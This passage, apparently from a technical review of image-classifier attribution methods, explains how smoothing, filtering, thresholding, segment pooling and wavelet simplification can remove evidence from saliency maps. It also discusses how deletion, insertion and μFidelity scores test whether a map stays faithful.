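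In the second row, the sky doubles the score when a beak is present. The score's slope with respect to the sky is again zero at the baseline, so the guided path changes the sky first and assigns it no attribution, although removing it halves the score. Guided Integrated Gradients can therefore leave a background out of the attribution map if it raises the classifier's score only when the object is also present.

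Kapishnikov and colleagues also describe anchors, which are points on the straight path that the guided path must pass through. More anchors bring the result closer to ordinary integrated gradients. A single anchor halfway along the path would give the sky pixel in the second row some credit, but would also restore some of the false credit in the first row.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares the methods on measures of noise. Guided Integrated Gradients did better than ordinary integrated gradients but not as well as SmoothGrad. One of the measures passes the finished map through a small filter with the rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1), estimates a variance from the result, and reports

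$$-\log_{10}(\text{variance}).$$

The measure captures how grainy a map looks. The filter gives 0 on a uniform map, and 16 and −16 on a checkerboard of +1 and −1. A checkerboard would therefore count as noise even if the classifier relied on exactly that pattern, and a blank map would receive an infinitely good score.

### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues blamed pooling and striding for much of the high-frequency power in gradients, and designed a method called FORGrad to remove it. FORGrad takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, deletes the frequencies above a cut-off, and transforms the result back. An attribution method then uses the filtered gradient in its usual formula.

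Muzellec and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method. They tested values from 224, which leaves the gradient unfiltered, down to almost zero, using 1,280 ImageNet photographs, and kept the value with the best average insertion-minus-deletion score. This score is high if the class probability rises quickly as pixels are added in the map's order and falls quickly as they are removed.

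The table gives this score for a ResNet-50 on 1,280 other photographs. It also shows the effect of filtering the finished map instead of the gradient, and the time needed for 100 maps.

| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered gradient | Filtered map | Seconds, unfiltered | Seconds, filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
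| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 46.6 | 48.3 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 41.5 | 40.6 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 42.1 | 40.9 |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | – | 626 | – |

Filtering adds very little computation. A filtered gradient map takes about 1/700 as long to compute as a RISE map, and filtered SmoothGrad scores within 0.04 of RISE in 1/13 of the time. Filtering did not improve VarGrad or SquareGrad.

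The gains were mostly smaller in other networks. The score for the gradient map rose from −0.01 to 0.06 in ConvNeXt and from 0.09 to 0.10 in a vision transformer. The score for integrated gradients in ConvNeXt fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

### A cut-off chosen by the reported score

Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise the score they then reported. Since "no filter" was one of the options, filtering could not lower the score on the photographs they used to choose the cut-off.

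Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off on one set of photographs and reported scores on another, so the method didn't simply fit the peculiarities of one set. A fair test would also sometimes produce small losses like those for VarGrad and for integrated gradients in ConvNeXt. They also reported two scores that played no part in choosing the cut-off. Stability under small amounts of noise improved for the gradient map, from 0.67 to 0.53 (lower is better), but got slightly worse for integrated gradients, from 0.72 to 0.76. μFidelity, which checks whether the credit given to random sets of pixels matches the fall in the classifier's score when those pixels are removed, hardly changed. They attribute this to the metric's bias towards high frequencies, because random grainy maps scored 0.31 on it and random smooth ones 0.14.

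Choosing the cut-off on separate photographs guards against overfitting to the test images, but the cut-off may still overfit the score used to choose it. The best cut-off for insertion minus deletion was not always the best for μFidelity. The size of the gain also depended on what replaced missing pixels during scoring. With random noise instead of zeros, SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03 and that of integrated gradients from 0.07 to 0.01, while the gradient map's gain stayed about the same, at 0.11.

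Most of the improvement seems to come from insertion. In the version with random noise, filtering raised the gradient map's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, while its deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. Across methods and networks, the Bayes factor was 11.33 for insertion and 1.79 for deletion; Muzellec and colleagues treat values above 5 as substantial evidence. A smooth map adds whole patches of the photograph at a time, and networks may recognise patches more easily than scattered pixels. The gain could therefore come from inserting pixels in a more recognisable order as well as from better attribution.

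A single cut-off also has to work for all classes. In the study's example, the best cut-off for gradient times input is 10 cycles per image. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, this removes every pattern in the gradient that repeats more often than about every 22 pixels, including those from feather bars a few pixels wide. If only a few classes depend on such detail, losing it barely affects an average over 1,280 photographs.

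### The order of filtering and multiplying

A four-pixel example shows how FORGrad can fail. Let a linear classifier have the weights 1, −1, 1, −1, and let the pixels be 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4. The score is

$$0.6 - 0.4 + 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.4.$$

The classifier responds only to the alternation, since a uniform row of 0.5 would score 0. The table applies a low-pass filter that removes the fastest wave, either before or after multiplying the gradient by the input:

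| Step | Filter the gradient first | Multiply first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| After the first operation | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, −0.4, 0.6, −0.4 |
| After the second operation | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Total credit | 0 | 0.4 |

Filtering the gradient before multiplying leaves a blank map and loses the whole score. If the multiplication is done first, filtering keeps the total and spreads it evenly over the row, so the map no longer shows the pattern of individual bars but still shows that this area raised the score.

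The attribution survives low-pass filtering because the gradient and the image alternate in step. The pixels lie 0.1 above and below their average of 0.5, and the weights have matching signs. Multiplying each weight by its pixel's deviation gives 0.1 everywhere, and the filter keeps this constant. Filtering the gradient before multiplying removes the alternation, so the attribution is lost.

For gradient times input, filtering the gradient before multiplying did better in the benchmark than filtering the product (0.26 against 0.22). This doesn't contradict the example, because one order can do better on average over ordinary photographs even if the other is right for a texture-dependent class. If the tests have shown that the classifier needs the feather bars, the analyst should multiply first and then filter, or leave the map unfiltered. A quick check is to compare the total credit before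 and after filtering, which falls from 0.4 to 0 in the example.

Taking absolute values before filtering would also keep this area bright, but it would preserve meaningless alternation just as well.

### Training a smoother network

The remaining remedy is to train a network whose gradient changes less from one image to the next. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, begin with a model that has a single unit, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, and show that its gradient satisfies

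$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

$H''$ measures how sharply the unit's response bends. In the sine example it reaches 250, so changing the pixel by 0.01 can change the response's slope by as much as 2.5. The bound gives no guarantee for a ReLU, because the bend at its corner is infinitely sharp, so the bound motivates the method but doesn't prove anything about most networks in use.

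Bhusal and colleagues combine feature-map smoothing with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. After the first convolutional or residual block, they insert a unit that blurs each channel with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original channels. This strengthens smooth content without removing fine detail.

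They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows results for gradient maps. Sparsity runs from 0, when all pixels have equal attribution, to 1, when a single pixel has all the attribution. Output instability is the change in the map relative to the change in the logits under small edits that don't change the label, so lower values are better.

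| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: accuracy, percent | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST: sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST: output instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy, percent | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
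| ImageNette: accuracy, percent | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable relative to the logits. Gaussian smoothing recovered part of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, and almost none on CIFAR-10. Using a median filter instead brought stability back to the level of ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette. On a different test, which compares the maps before and after adding random noise to the image, adversarial training improved stability and Gaussian smoothing improved it further.

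The cost in accuracy is large. On ImageNette, the error rate rose from under 4 percent to 33 percent.

Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision also rated gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, without knowing which network each map came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 for ordinary training to 3.33 for adversarial training with smoothing. Agreement with "I trust the model's classification" rose from 2.02 to 3.14, even though the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors. The ratings show that people like sparse, coherent maps, but they don't measure whether such maps are more faithful.

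Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with a pixel-removal score called ROAD. For gradient maps, the networks with smoothing scored highest on all three datasets. But ROAD tests each map against the network it came from, so these scores can show that the new map is faithful to the new network, but not what the original network was doing.

If the gull classifier is retrained, the new network's map can't explain the old network's decision about the photograph, even if both networks classify the bird as a gull. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training can change which spatial frequencies a network is sensitive to. If the specks on the wing disappear from the map after retraining, the new network may have a steadier gradient, or it may have stopped using the feather bars.

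Retraining makes sense if the smoother network will replace the original in use and its lower accuracy is acceptable. The tests for texture and background then have to be repeated on the new network.

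## Denoising by discarding units, negative values or regions

Averaging and filtering spread attribution out or smooth it away. Other methods set part of it to zero, either inside the network during the backward pass or in the finished map. Because discarded values leave no trace, the result can look very clean, but a reader can't tell whether the dark sky behind the gull held noise or evidence.

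### Dropping negative signals on the way back

In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU unit passes back the signal from the layer above if the image activated the unit, and zero otherwise. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced deconvolution, which sets only negative values to zero, whether or not the image activated the unit. Working back through each layer, it returns each value to the position from which max-pooling took it, applies this ReLU rule, and then applies the layer's filters in reverse.

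Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed, applies both conditions. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the three rules side by side. With $z$ as the unit's input, $R$ as the signal from above, and $\mathbb{I}$ as 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the unit passes on

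- $\mathbb{I}(z>0)\,R$ in ordinary backpropagation,
- $\mathbb{I}(R>0)\,R$ in deconvolution,
- $\mathbb{I}(z>0)\,\mathbb{I}(R>0)\,R$ in guided backpropagation.

Four invented units show the difference:

| Unit's input | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

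A negative signal means that a stronger response from the unit would lower the score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that both methods can therefore miss inputs that lower the output. In a photograph of a gull at an airport, the tarmac might lower the gull score but would appear dark in the map.

The rule can also delete evidence in favour of the class. Suppose the gull score contains the term $-\max(0,\,2-s)$, where $s$ is the brightness of the sky and equals 1. Brightening the sky raises the score with a slope of +1, because it weakens a unit that counts against "gull". But the backward signal that reaches the unit is −1, and it would become positive only after passing through the unit and being multiplied by the −1 weight on $s$. Both methods discard the negative signal at the unit, so they assign the sky no attribution.

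### Sharp maps that copy the photograph

Guided backpropagation produces crisp maps in which a viewer can recognise the animal in the image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that much of this crispness arises because the method partly reconstructs the input image.

A two-pixel patch shows how guided backpropagation can reproduce its input. Suppose the pixels are 1 and −1, one brighter and one darker than average, and an untrained layer contains many copies of four filters: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The patch activates only (1, 0) and (0, −1). Because the network is untrained, about half the copies of these two filters receive positive signals from the layers above and half negative ones, so their contributions largely cancel in the true gradient. Guided backpropagation keeps only the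 positive signals, so the sum is a multiple of (1, 0) + (0, −1) = (1, −1), which is the patch itself, whichever class the analyst chooses.

Nie and colleagues proved the general version for an untrained network with one convolutional layer and enough filters. In their experiment, 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels were enough to make a cat recognisable. Small filters matter because they leave only a small patch to reconstruct. A fully connected network, in which every hidden unit took the whole picture as input, produced a worse image with 70,000 units than the convolutional network did with 64 filters. Deconvolution produced noise in the simple network but a recognisable cat after they added max-pooling.

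Training makes the reconstruction selective. First-layer filters often respond to edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more. However, Nie and colleagues found that replacing the final dense layers of a trained VGG16, which turn image features into class scores, with random ones hardly changed the guided backpropagation map. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching from one class score to another changed the gradient map much more than it changed the other two maps.

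They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby". Of the three maps, only the gradient map changed. This test is less convincing, because gradients can also change sharply when an imperceptible alteration doesn't change the predicted label.

In a trained network, the learned filters determine which patches survive in a guided backpropagation map, so the claim that these maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions goes too far. A map can show what kind of content gets through the convolutional layers, but not whether that content supports "gull" or "aeroplane". The feather bars may look sharp without affecting the gull score, while a smooth blue sky may vanish even though its colour matters. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what patterns excite a particular unit, and losing counter-evidence and smooth backgrounds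 is acceptable for that purpose.

Guided Grad-CAM is meant to restore the class information missing from guided backpropagation. As *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes, it multiplies a Grad-CAM map and a guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel. The coarse Grad-CAM map limits where attribution can appear, but the fine pattern inside that area still comes from guided backpropagation's partial reconstruction of the image. Sharp feather bars in the combined map are therefore no better evidence that the classifier uses them than the same bars in the guided backpropagation map.

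### RectGrad and its threshold

RectGrad, the method of Kim and colleagues, raises the bar for passing a signal back. Each unit multiplies its activation $a_i$ by the signal $R_i$ from above, and passes the signal on only if the product exceeds a threshold τ:

$$R_i^{\text{passed}} = \mathbb{I}(a_i R_i > \tau)\, R_i$$

At the pixels, the method multiplies the remaining signal by the input and sets negative results to zero. With τ = 0, the result equals guided backpropagation times the input, with negative values set to zero.

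Kim and colleagues explain the rule with a layer of four units. The table applies two thresholds to their numbers:

| Unit | Activation | Signal from above | Product | Passed on, τ = 0 | Passed on, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four products add up to −77, so this layer counts heavily against the class. The products left after the cut at 0 add up to +23, and those left after the cut at 10 add up to +20. Both cuts remove the unit with the largest effect.

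Kim and colleagues do this deliberately. They argue that a classifier chooses the class with the largest logit, so the important units are those that raise that logit most. They also tried ranking units in the lower layers by absolute product, but rejected this because the maps often highlighted the background or missed the object's distinctive features. Those maps may have been noisy, but they may also have shown context or evidence against the class that the network used.

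In practice, τ is set to a percentile of the products in each layer. At the 98th percentile, about 2 percent of the units pass their signals on. Most activations in a ReLU network are zero, so their products are also zero, and the threshold stays close to zero over a wide range of percentiles. In three photographs of cabbage butterflies, the maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles. They showed the butterfly and some flowers or grass between the 80th and 90th, and concentrated on the spots on its wings above the 95th.

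That the flowers disappeared from the stricter map shows only that their units ranked below those for the spots. To find out whether the flowers were evidence, the analyst would replace them with plain foliage, leave the butterfly untouched, and measure how much the probability of "cabbage butterfly" falls. As a control, the analyst would make an equal edit to leaves elsewhere. If only the first edit lowers the probability, the stricter map has lost evidence. Repeating the test with blurred wings would show whether the flowers matter only when the spots are hard to see.

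A percentile also doesn't measure absolute strength. If one unit for the wing spots contributes 5 to the score and ten flower units contribute 1 each, a threshold that keeps only the strongest unit discards 10 of the 15 points. The same percentile setting would still mark something in a photograph with no strong cue.

Kim and colleagues tested the selected pixels by keeping them, replacing the rest with a constant, and retraining a network on the resulting images. Averaged over different amounts of replacement, accuracy was about 66 percent with RectGrad's pixels, compared with 56 percent for random pixels and 55 percent for pixels chosen with the gradient map. This is good evidence that RectGrad finds informative pixels, though the choice of pixels may itself reveal the label, as in the experiments on sufficient input subsets. The test doesn't show that the original network ignored the pixels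 RectGrad discarded.

It is also unclear whether RectGrad avoids the reconstruction problem. Kim and colleagues argue that its products violate the assumptions of the proof by Nie and colleagues, but the proof's conclusion could still hold for RectGrad. They themselves recommend percentiles above 80 so that the map highlights important regions "instead of reconstruct input images". In their tests with altered photographs, most RectGrad maps changed with the label, but some did not.

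They also blank out the border of the signal before it passes back through padded convolutions, because padding can cause spuriously high activations there. They saw no serious loss from this, but an analyst who suspects the classifier uses the edges of the frame should compute the map without this step.

RectGrad is most likely to lose context, counter-evidence and cues spread over many weak units. This loss is acceptable when the analyst wants to find the strongest supporting detail, such as the one mark that suggests a particular species.

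### Cutting the finished map

The simplest cut keeps the highest values in a finished map and, unlike clipping, sets the rest to zero.

Suppose 10,000 sky pixels have a credit of 0.001 each and 100 beak pixels have 0.05 each. The sky then has 10 points of credit in total and the beak has 5. Keeping the top 1 percent of these 10,100 pixels leaves the beak and one sky pixel, which removes two thirds of the credit. Credit spread over fine texture on a large wing would be lost in the same way. Analysts who use such a cut should report the share of credit it removed as well as the share of pixels. The loss is acceptable when the map is only used to choose the first few places to edit in a follow-up test.

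Applying a percentile threshold to a finished attribution map can separate noise from evidence only if the noise has smaller values. Kim and colleagues found that thresholding other methods' maps at the 95th percentile removed less background attribution than RectGrad did. They attribute this to the growth of background gradients during backpropagation, which happens before the threshold is applied to the pixels.

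Removing negative values is another common step. In the suppressor example, this deletes the credit of −3, so the map shows only 4 and no longer adds up to the score of 1. With integrated gradients, changing the baseline from black to white can turn a pixel's credit from positive to negative, and the pixel then disappears from the map.

Some methods, by design, can't show evidence against a class. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored three of them, Grad-CAM and two mask-based methods, only on positive contributions. In the study's hand-built network, pixels in the colours of other classes lowered the probability of the target class, so a positive-only map necessarily omitted part of the correct attribution. Such a map can show what supports "gull", but not why a classifier was only 60 percent confident or nearly chose "aeroplane".

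### Pooling credit over segments

XRAI first adds up credits within regions and then ranks the regions. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar colour. Do this six times with different settings, so that the result doesn't depend on one division, and ignore segments smaller than 20 pixels.
2. Widen each segment by 5 pixels so that it includes both sides of its edges.
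3. Compute integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline.
4. Starting from an empty mask, add the segment with the highest credit per unit of area. Repeat until the mask covers the photograph or no segments remain.

Summing the credits in a region before discarding anything allows positive and negative values to cancel. If two neighbouring sky pixels have credits of +1 and −1, their sum is 0, and the region drops down the ranking. If the analyst removes negative values first, the region's sum is 1, and the noise looks like evidence.

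To support pooling, Kapishnikov and colleagues simulated functions of two pixels. Each function has a sharp peak where both pixels equal 127, so both matter equally there. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one pixel no attribution because the function varied irregularly along the path to the peak, but the two attributions always added up to 1.

They then extend this to parts of a photograph. If adding a cat to an empty picture raises the probability of "cat" from 0 to 1, and then adding a dog lowers it to 0.6, they assign the dog −0.4. But the guarantee about sums covers only the whole image. Integrated gradients fades both animals in together, so if the dog's effect depends on the cat, the dog's region can get a total other than −0.4.

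Cancellation can also hide real evidence. The bars on a wing might add 6 points to the gull score while the wing's outline subtracts 6 because it resembles a tern's. A segment containing both has a sum of zero, although editing either cue alone would change the score. Dividing by area can hide a small cue in a large segment. A faint watermark of 100 pixels with a total credit of 5 averages only 0.0005 if it lies in a sky segment of 10,000 otherwise uncredited pixels. This ranks below a wing segment of 1,000 pixels with a total credit of 1, which averages 0.001. One of the six divisions of the image may isolate the watermark, but all six could fail to isolate a translucent mark in a varied background.

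Results also depend on how well the segments match the cues. Zhang and colleagues tested LIME, a method that estimates one effect for each segment by hiding segments in different combinations. LIME failed their faithfulness test at a threshold of 0.5 with the segmentation algorithm that XRAI also uses, and at 0.6 with a second algorithm. It passed at both thresholds with Segment Anything, a large trained segmentation model. XRAI's six divisions may reduce this dependence, but no division into wing-sized regions can show which feather bars the classifier uses.

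XRAI's own benchmark gradually sharpens a blurred photograph, starting with the pixels that score highest in the map, and records the classifier's performance. On a ResNet-50, XRAI scored 0.749 on the probability-based measure, slightly below Grad-CAM's 0.760, and 0.728 on the accuracy-based measure, where Grad-CAM scored 0.727. Both methods did much better than integrated gradients without pooling. Like the insertion score, this test may favour methods that restore whole patches of the photograph.

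Sarpong and Commey describe XRAI as a layer on top of integrated gradients that makes the explanation easier to read without changing the underlying attribution. It therefore inherits errors from the baseline. XRAI is useful for finding which large parts of the scene matter, provided the analyst keeps the ranking of regions. Kapishnikov and colleagues give the example of a husky in snow, where the second-ranked region may reveal that the classifier also uses the snow. Showing only the top 5 percent of the area could hide that region.

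### Object masks and maps from deeper layers

Multiplying the attribution map by a mask of the gull removes all attribution from the sky, even when the classifier relies on the sky. Masking is the most certain of these methods to remove context.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, note that an object's outline isn't a fair reference for maps of real photographs, because the classifier may use the background. To make images where the outline is a fair reference, they placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99 percent accuracy.

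Even there, the outline doesn't exactly mark which pixels matter. The backgrounds can't predict the class, but a network finds the edge of a circle by comparing pixels on both sides of it, so changing the pixels just outside the circle can change the score. A strict mask would count any credit given to those pixels as a mistake.

Masking an attribution map is acceptable when the question is only about the object, such as whether a gull's beak or wing contributes more. The caption should then give the share of attribution that fell outside the mask, because a map that shows only the gull is a partial explanation if, for example, 40 percent fell on the sky.

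In the same paper, Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, which suppresses background specks without an object mask. An early layer may give a map of 56 by 56 cells, which is much finer but noisier than the usual late-layer map. RefineCAM cleans the early map by multiplying it by the late one. Suppose a wing edge and a speck in the sky both score 0.8 in the early map, while the wing scores 0.9 and the sky 0.1 in the late map. The products are 0.72 for the wing edge and 0.08 for the speck.

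Unlike an object mask, this method keeps background regions that the deep map marks as important. It loses evidence that the deep map misses, such as a thin cue that vanishes in a coarse cell, or anything that lowers the score. It suits an analyst who has already checked the coarse map by editing the photograph and now wants sharper boundaries.

Domeniconi and colleagues report that RefineCAM consistently beats existing methods on ARCC, a score they designed. ARCC is the harmonic mean of three values: the pixel-removal score ROAD, the map's stability when the map is used to mask the photograph, and 1 minus the amount of active attribution. The last value rises when a method discards more attribution. With a ROAD score of 0.3 and a stability of 0.8, cutting the active amount from 0.5 to 0.1 raises ARCC from 0.46 to 0.53, even if the map is no more faithful. ROAD alone would better show whether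 RefineCAM has kept the evidence.

### Keeping a simplified picture

CartoonX, from *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), discards components of the photograph rather than pixels. It searches for a piecewise smooth image, made of smooth areas separated by edges, that preserves the classifier's output.

The method uses wavelets, which break an image into local differences at several scales. A Fourier wave runs across the whole row, whereas a fine wavelet covers only a small part of it. The simplest wavelets divide the row 9, 3, 7, 1 into four components. The table gives the contribution of each to the scores of the two invented classifiers, ignoring the tiny ripple:

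| Component | Values | Striped classifier | Rippled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Left half against right half | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detail on the left | 3, −3, 0, 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Detail on the right | 0, 0, 3, −3 | 60 | 0 |

CartoonX gives each component's coefficient $h_i$ a mask value $s_i$ between 0 and 1. It replaces the masked part with random noise $v_i$, whose mean and spread match the coefficients at that scale, and rebuilds the picture $y$ from $s \odot h + (1-s) \odot v$. It then searches for the mask that minimises

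$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[d(\Phi(x), \Phi(y))\big] + \lambda \sum_i s_i.$$

The first term measures how much the classifier's output $\Phi$ changes, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each component kept. Image compression also keeps a few wavelet coefficients, but it chooses them to preserve the image rather than the classifier's output.

CartoonX chooses which components to keep based on the classifier, so it can keep the alternation for the striped classifier and drop it for the rippled one, which a fixed low-pass filter can't do. But the penalty on each component kept works against texture made of many small parts. Suppose the gull's outline takes one component and contributes 0.3 to the probability, while 100 feather bars take one component each and contribute 0.004 each. With squared distance as the measure and λ = 0.01, the best mask keeps the outline and drops every bar, because dropping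 the bars adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the objective and keeping them would add $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. The simplified picture then shows a smooth wing, although the bars accounted for 0.4 of the probability.

Kolek and colleagues report that CartoonX preserves the output better with fewer coefficients than competing methods. But a coarse wavelet coefficient can describe a large area, so 100 coefficients can cover more of the image than 100 pixels. The coefficients CartoonX keeps are also only sufficient for the decision, like the pixel subsets and frequency masks in the earlier tests.

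*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) explains that CartoonX makes its final picture by multiplying the mask by the wavelet coefficients of a greyscale copy and converting the result back into an image. A blue sky therefore appears grey even if its colour was the evidence. Black wingtips stay black when the method keeps them, so they can look as if it removed them.

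*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) criticises CartoonX for leaving blurry areas that are hard to interpret and for having no clear advantage over smooth pixel masks. Its alternative, ShearletX, replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and can point in many directions. Shearlets represent edges more efficiently, so long, straight feather bars should need fewer shearlets than irregular speckles. ShearletX also removes the blur, which makes the picture clearer but may remove the only sign that the classifier uses the overall brightness of an area and not its detail.

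Both methods are most likely to lose weak, widespread texture. They are useful for investigating a misclassification, when the analyst wants a simple image that still produces the error. If a few smooth shapes and edges are enough for the classifier to call a gull an "aeroplane", the analyst can edit those shapes in the original image and see whether the answer changes.

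## Checking that a cleaned map has kept the evidence

To find out whether cleaning has removed evidence, the analyst has to change the photograph and run the classifier again. Several standard scores are based on this test, but researchers designed most of them to rank attribution methods over many photographs, and each can miss evidence lost from a single map.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion replaces a photograph's pixels in order of credit, highest first, with a fill-in value such as black, and records the class probability as they are replaced. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from an image filled with that value and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

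The table gives invented deletion curves for the gull photograph:

| Pixels replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The area is the sum of the average heights of the curve's four quarters, each multiplied by 0.25. If the insertion curve in the map's order has an area of 0.64, the combined score is 0.64 − 0.29 = 0.35.

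Each of the two scores is blind to one kind of lost evidence. Divide the photograph into the wing, the sky and the rest. The raw map ranks them in that order, while the cleaned map has lost the sky and ranks it last. One invented classifier gives "gull" a probability of 0.90 only if both wing and sky are visible, and 0.10 otherwise. Another needs only one of the two. The table shows the probability after each of the three steps:

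| | Raw map's order | Cleaned map's order |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed, deletion | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Both needed, insertion | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.90 |
| One is enough, deletion | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 |
| One is enough, insertion | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 |

When the classifier needs both cues, deleting the wing alone sharply lowers the probability, so a deletion test can't reveal that the map has lost the sky. An insertion test misses the same loss when one cue is enough, because restoring the wing alone brings the probability back. An analyst comparing a raw and a cleaned map should therefore look at the deletion and insertion curves separately, since a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other.

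### How the fill-in and the grain affect these scores

The fill-in value determines what counts as removal, just as the baseline does for integrated gradients. Blurring a smooth sky barely changes its colour, so a map that leaves out the sky will pass a deletion test with a blurred fill-in, even if the classifier relies on that colour.

An attribution method also has an advantage if it represents missing pixels the same way the test does. The random masking in RISE, for example, is close to what insertion with a black fill-in measures. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that this kind of match may help explain why masking methods do well. Their example, occlusion, fits this explanation poorly because it scored only 0.20, barely above the gradient map. RISE fits better, since it had the highest score.

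The grain of a map affects its insertion and deletion scores because it determines the shape of the damage to the photograph. Smooth maps tend to score better on insertion because they restore whole patches, as the FORGrad results suggested. Grainy maps tend to score better on deletion because they cover the photograph in speckle the classifier has never seen, and the probability may collapse for that reason alone.

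Ties are another problem with thresholded maps. If a threshold has set 95 percent of the pixels to zero, the program still has to remove those pixels in some order. If it goes row by row, it will start with the sky simply because the sky is at the top. Breaking ties at random and repeating the test a few times avoids this.

Maps that reveal little about the decision can also score highly. Guided backpropagation partly copies the photograph and hardly depends on the chosen class, yet on the ResNet-50 it scored 0.31, as high as Grad-CAM. Muzellec and colleagues also ranked the methods by this score plus μFidelity, minus the map's instability under small noise. Before filtering, VarGrad came first with 0.82 and guided backpropagation third with 0.48. Much of VarGrad's lead came from its near-perfect stability, which a map that never changed would also have.

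### μFidelity

μFidelity doesn't follow the map's ranking. It picks random sets of pixels, replaces each set with a fill-in value $b$, and checks whether sets with more credit cause larger drops in the score:

$$\mu F = \operatorname{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i \in S} R_i,\ \ f(x) - f(x_{S \to b})\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is the credit of pixel $i$, and $x_{S \to b}$ is the photograph with the pixels in set $S$ replaced.

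The result depends on how the sets are drawn, and if they are patches, μFidelity can't detect the loss of detail finer than a patch. For the row 9, 3, 7, 1 and a black fill-in, removing one pixel from the invented striped classifier's input lowers its score by 99, −27, 77 or −9, exactly as gradient times input predicts. Averaging neighbouring pairs smooths that map to 36, 36, 34, 34. If each set contains a single pixel, the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.02, so μFidelity detects the loss. But if the sets are the left pair and the right pair, the drops are 72 and 68, and the smoothed map predicts both exactly.

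In practice, μFidelity gives grainy maps higher scores, as the random maps showed. Muzellec and colleagues don't establish why. Possibly, larger sets cause larger drops and also contain more credit. If the sets consist of patches and vary in size, the credit in a grainy random map averages out within each patch, so a set's total credit closely follows its size. In a smooth random map, the total also depends on where the patches fall.

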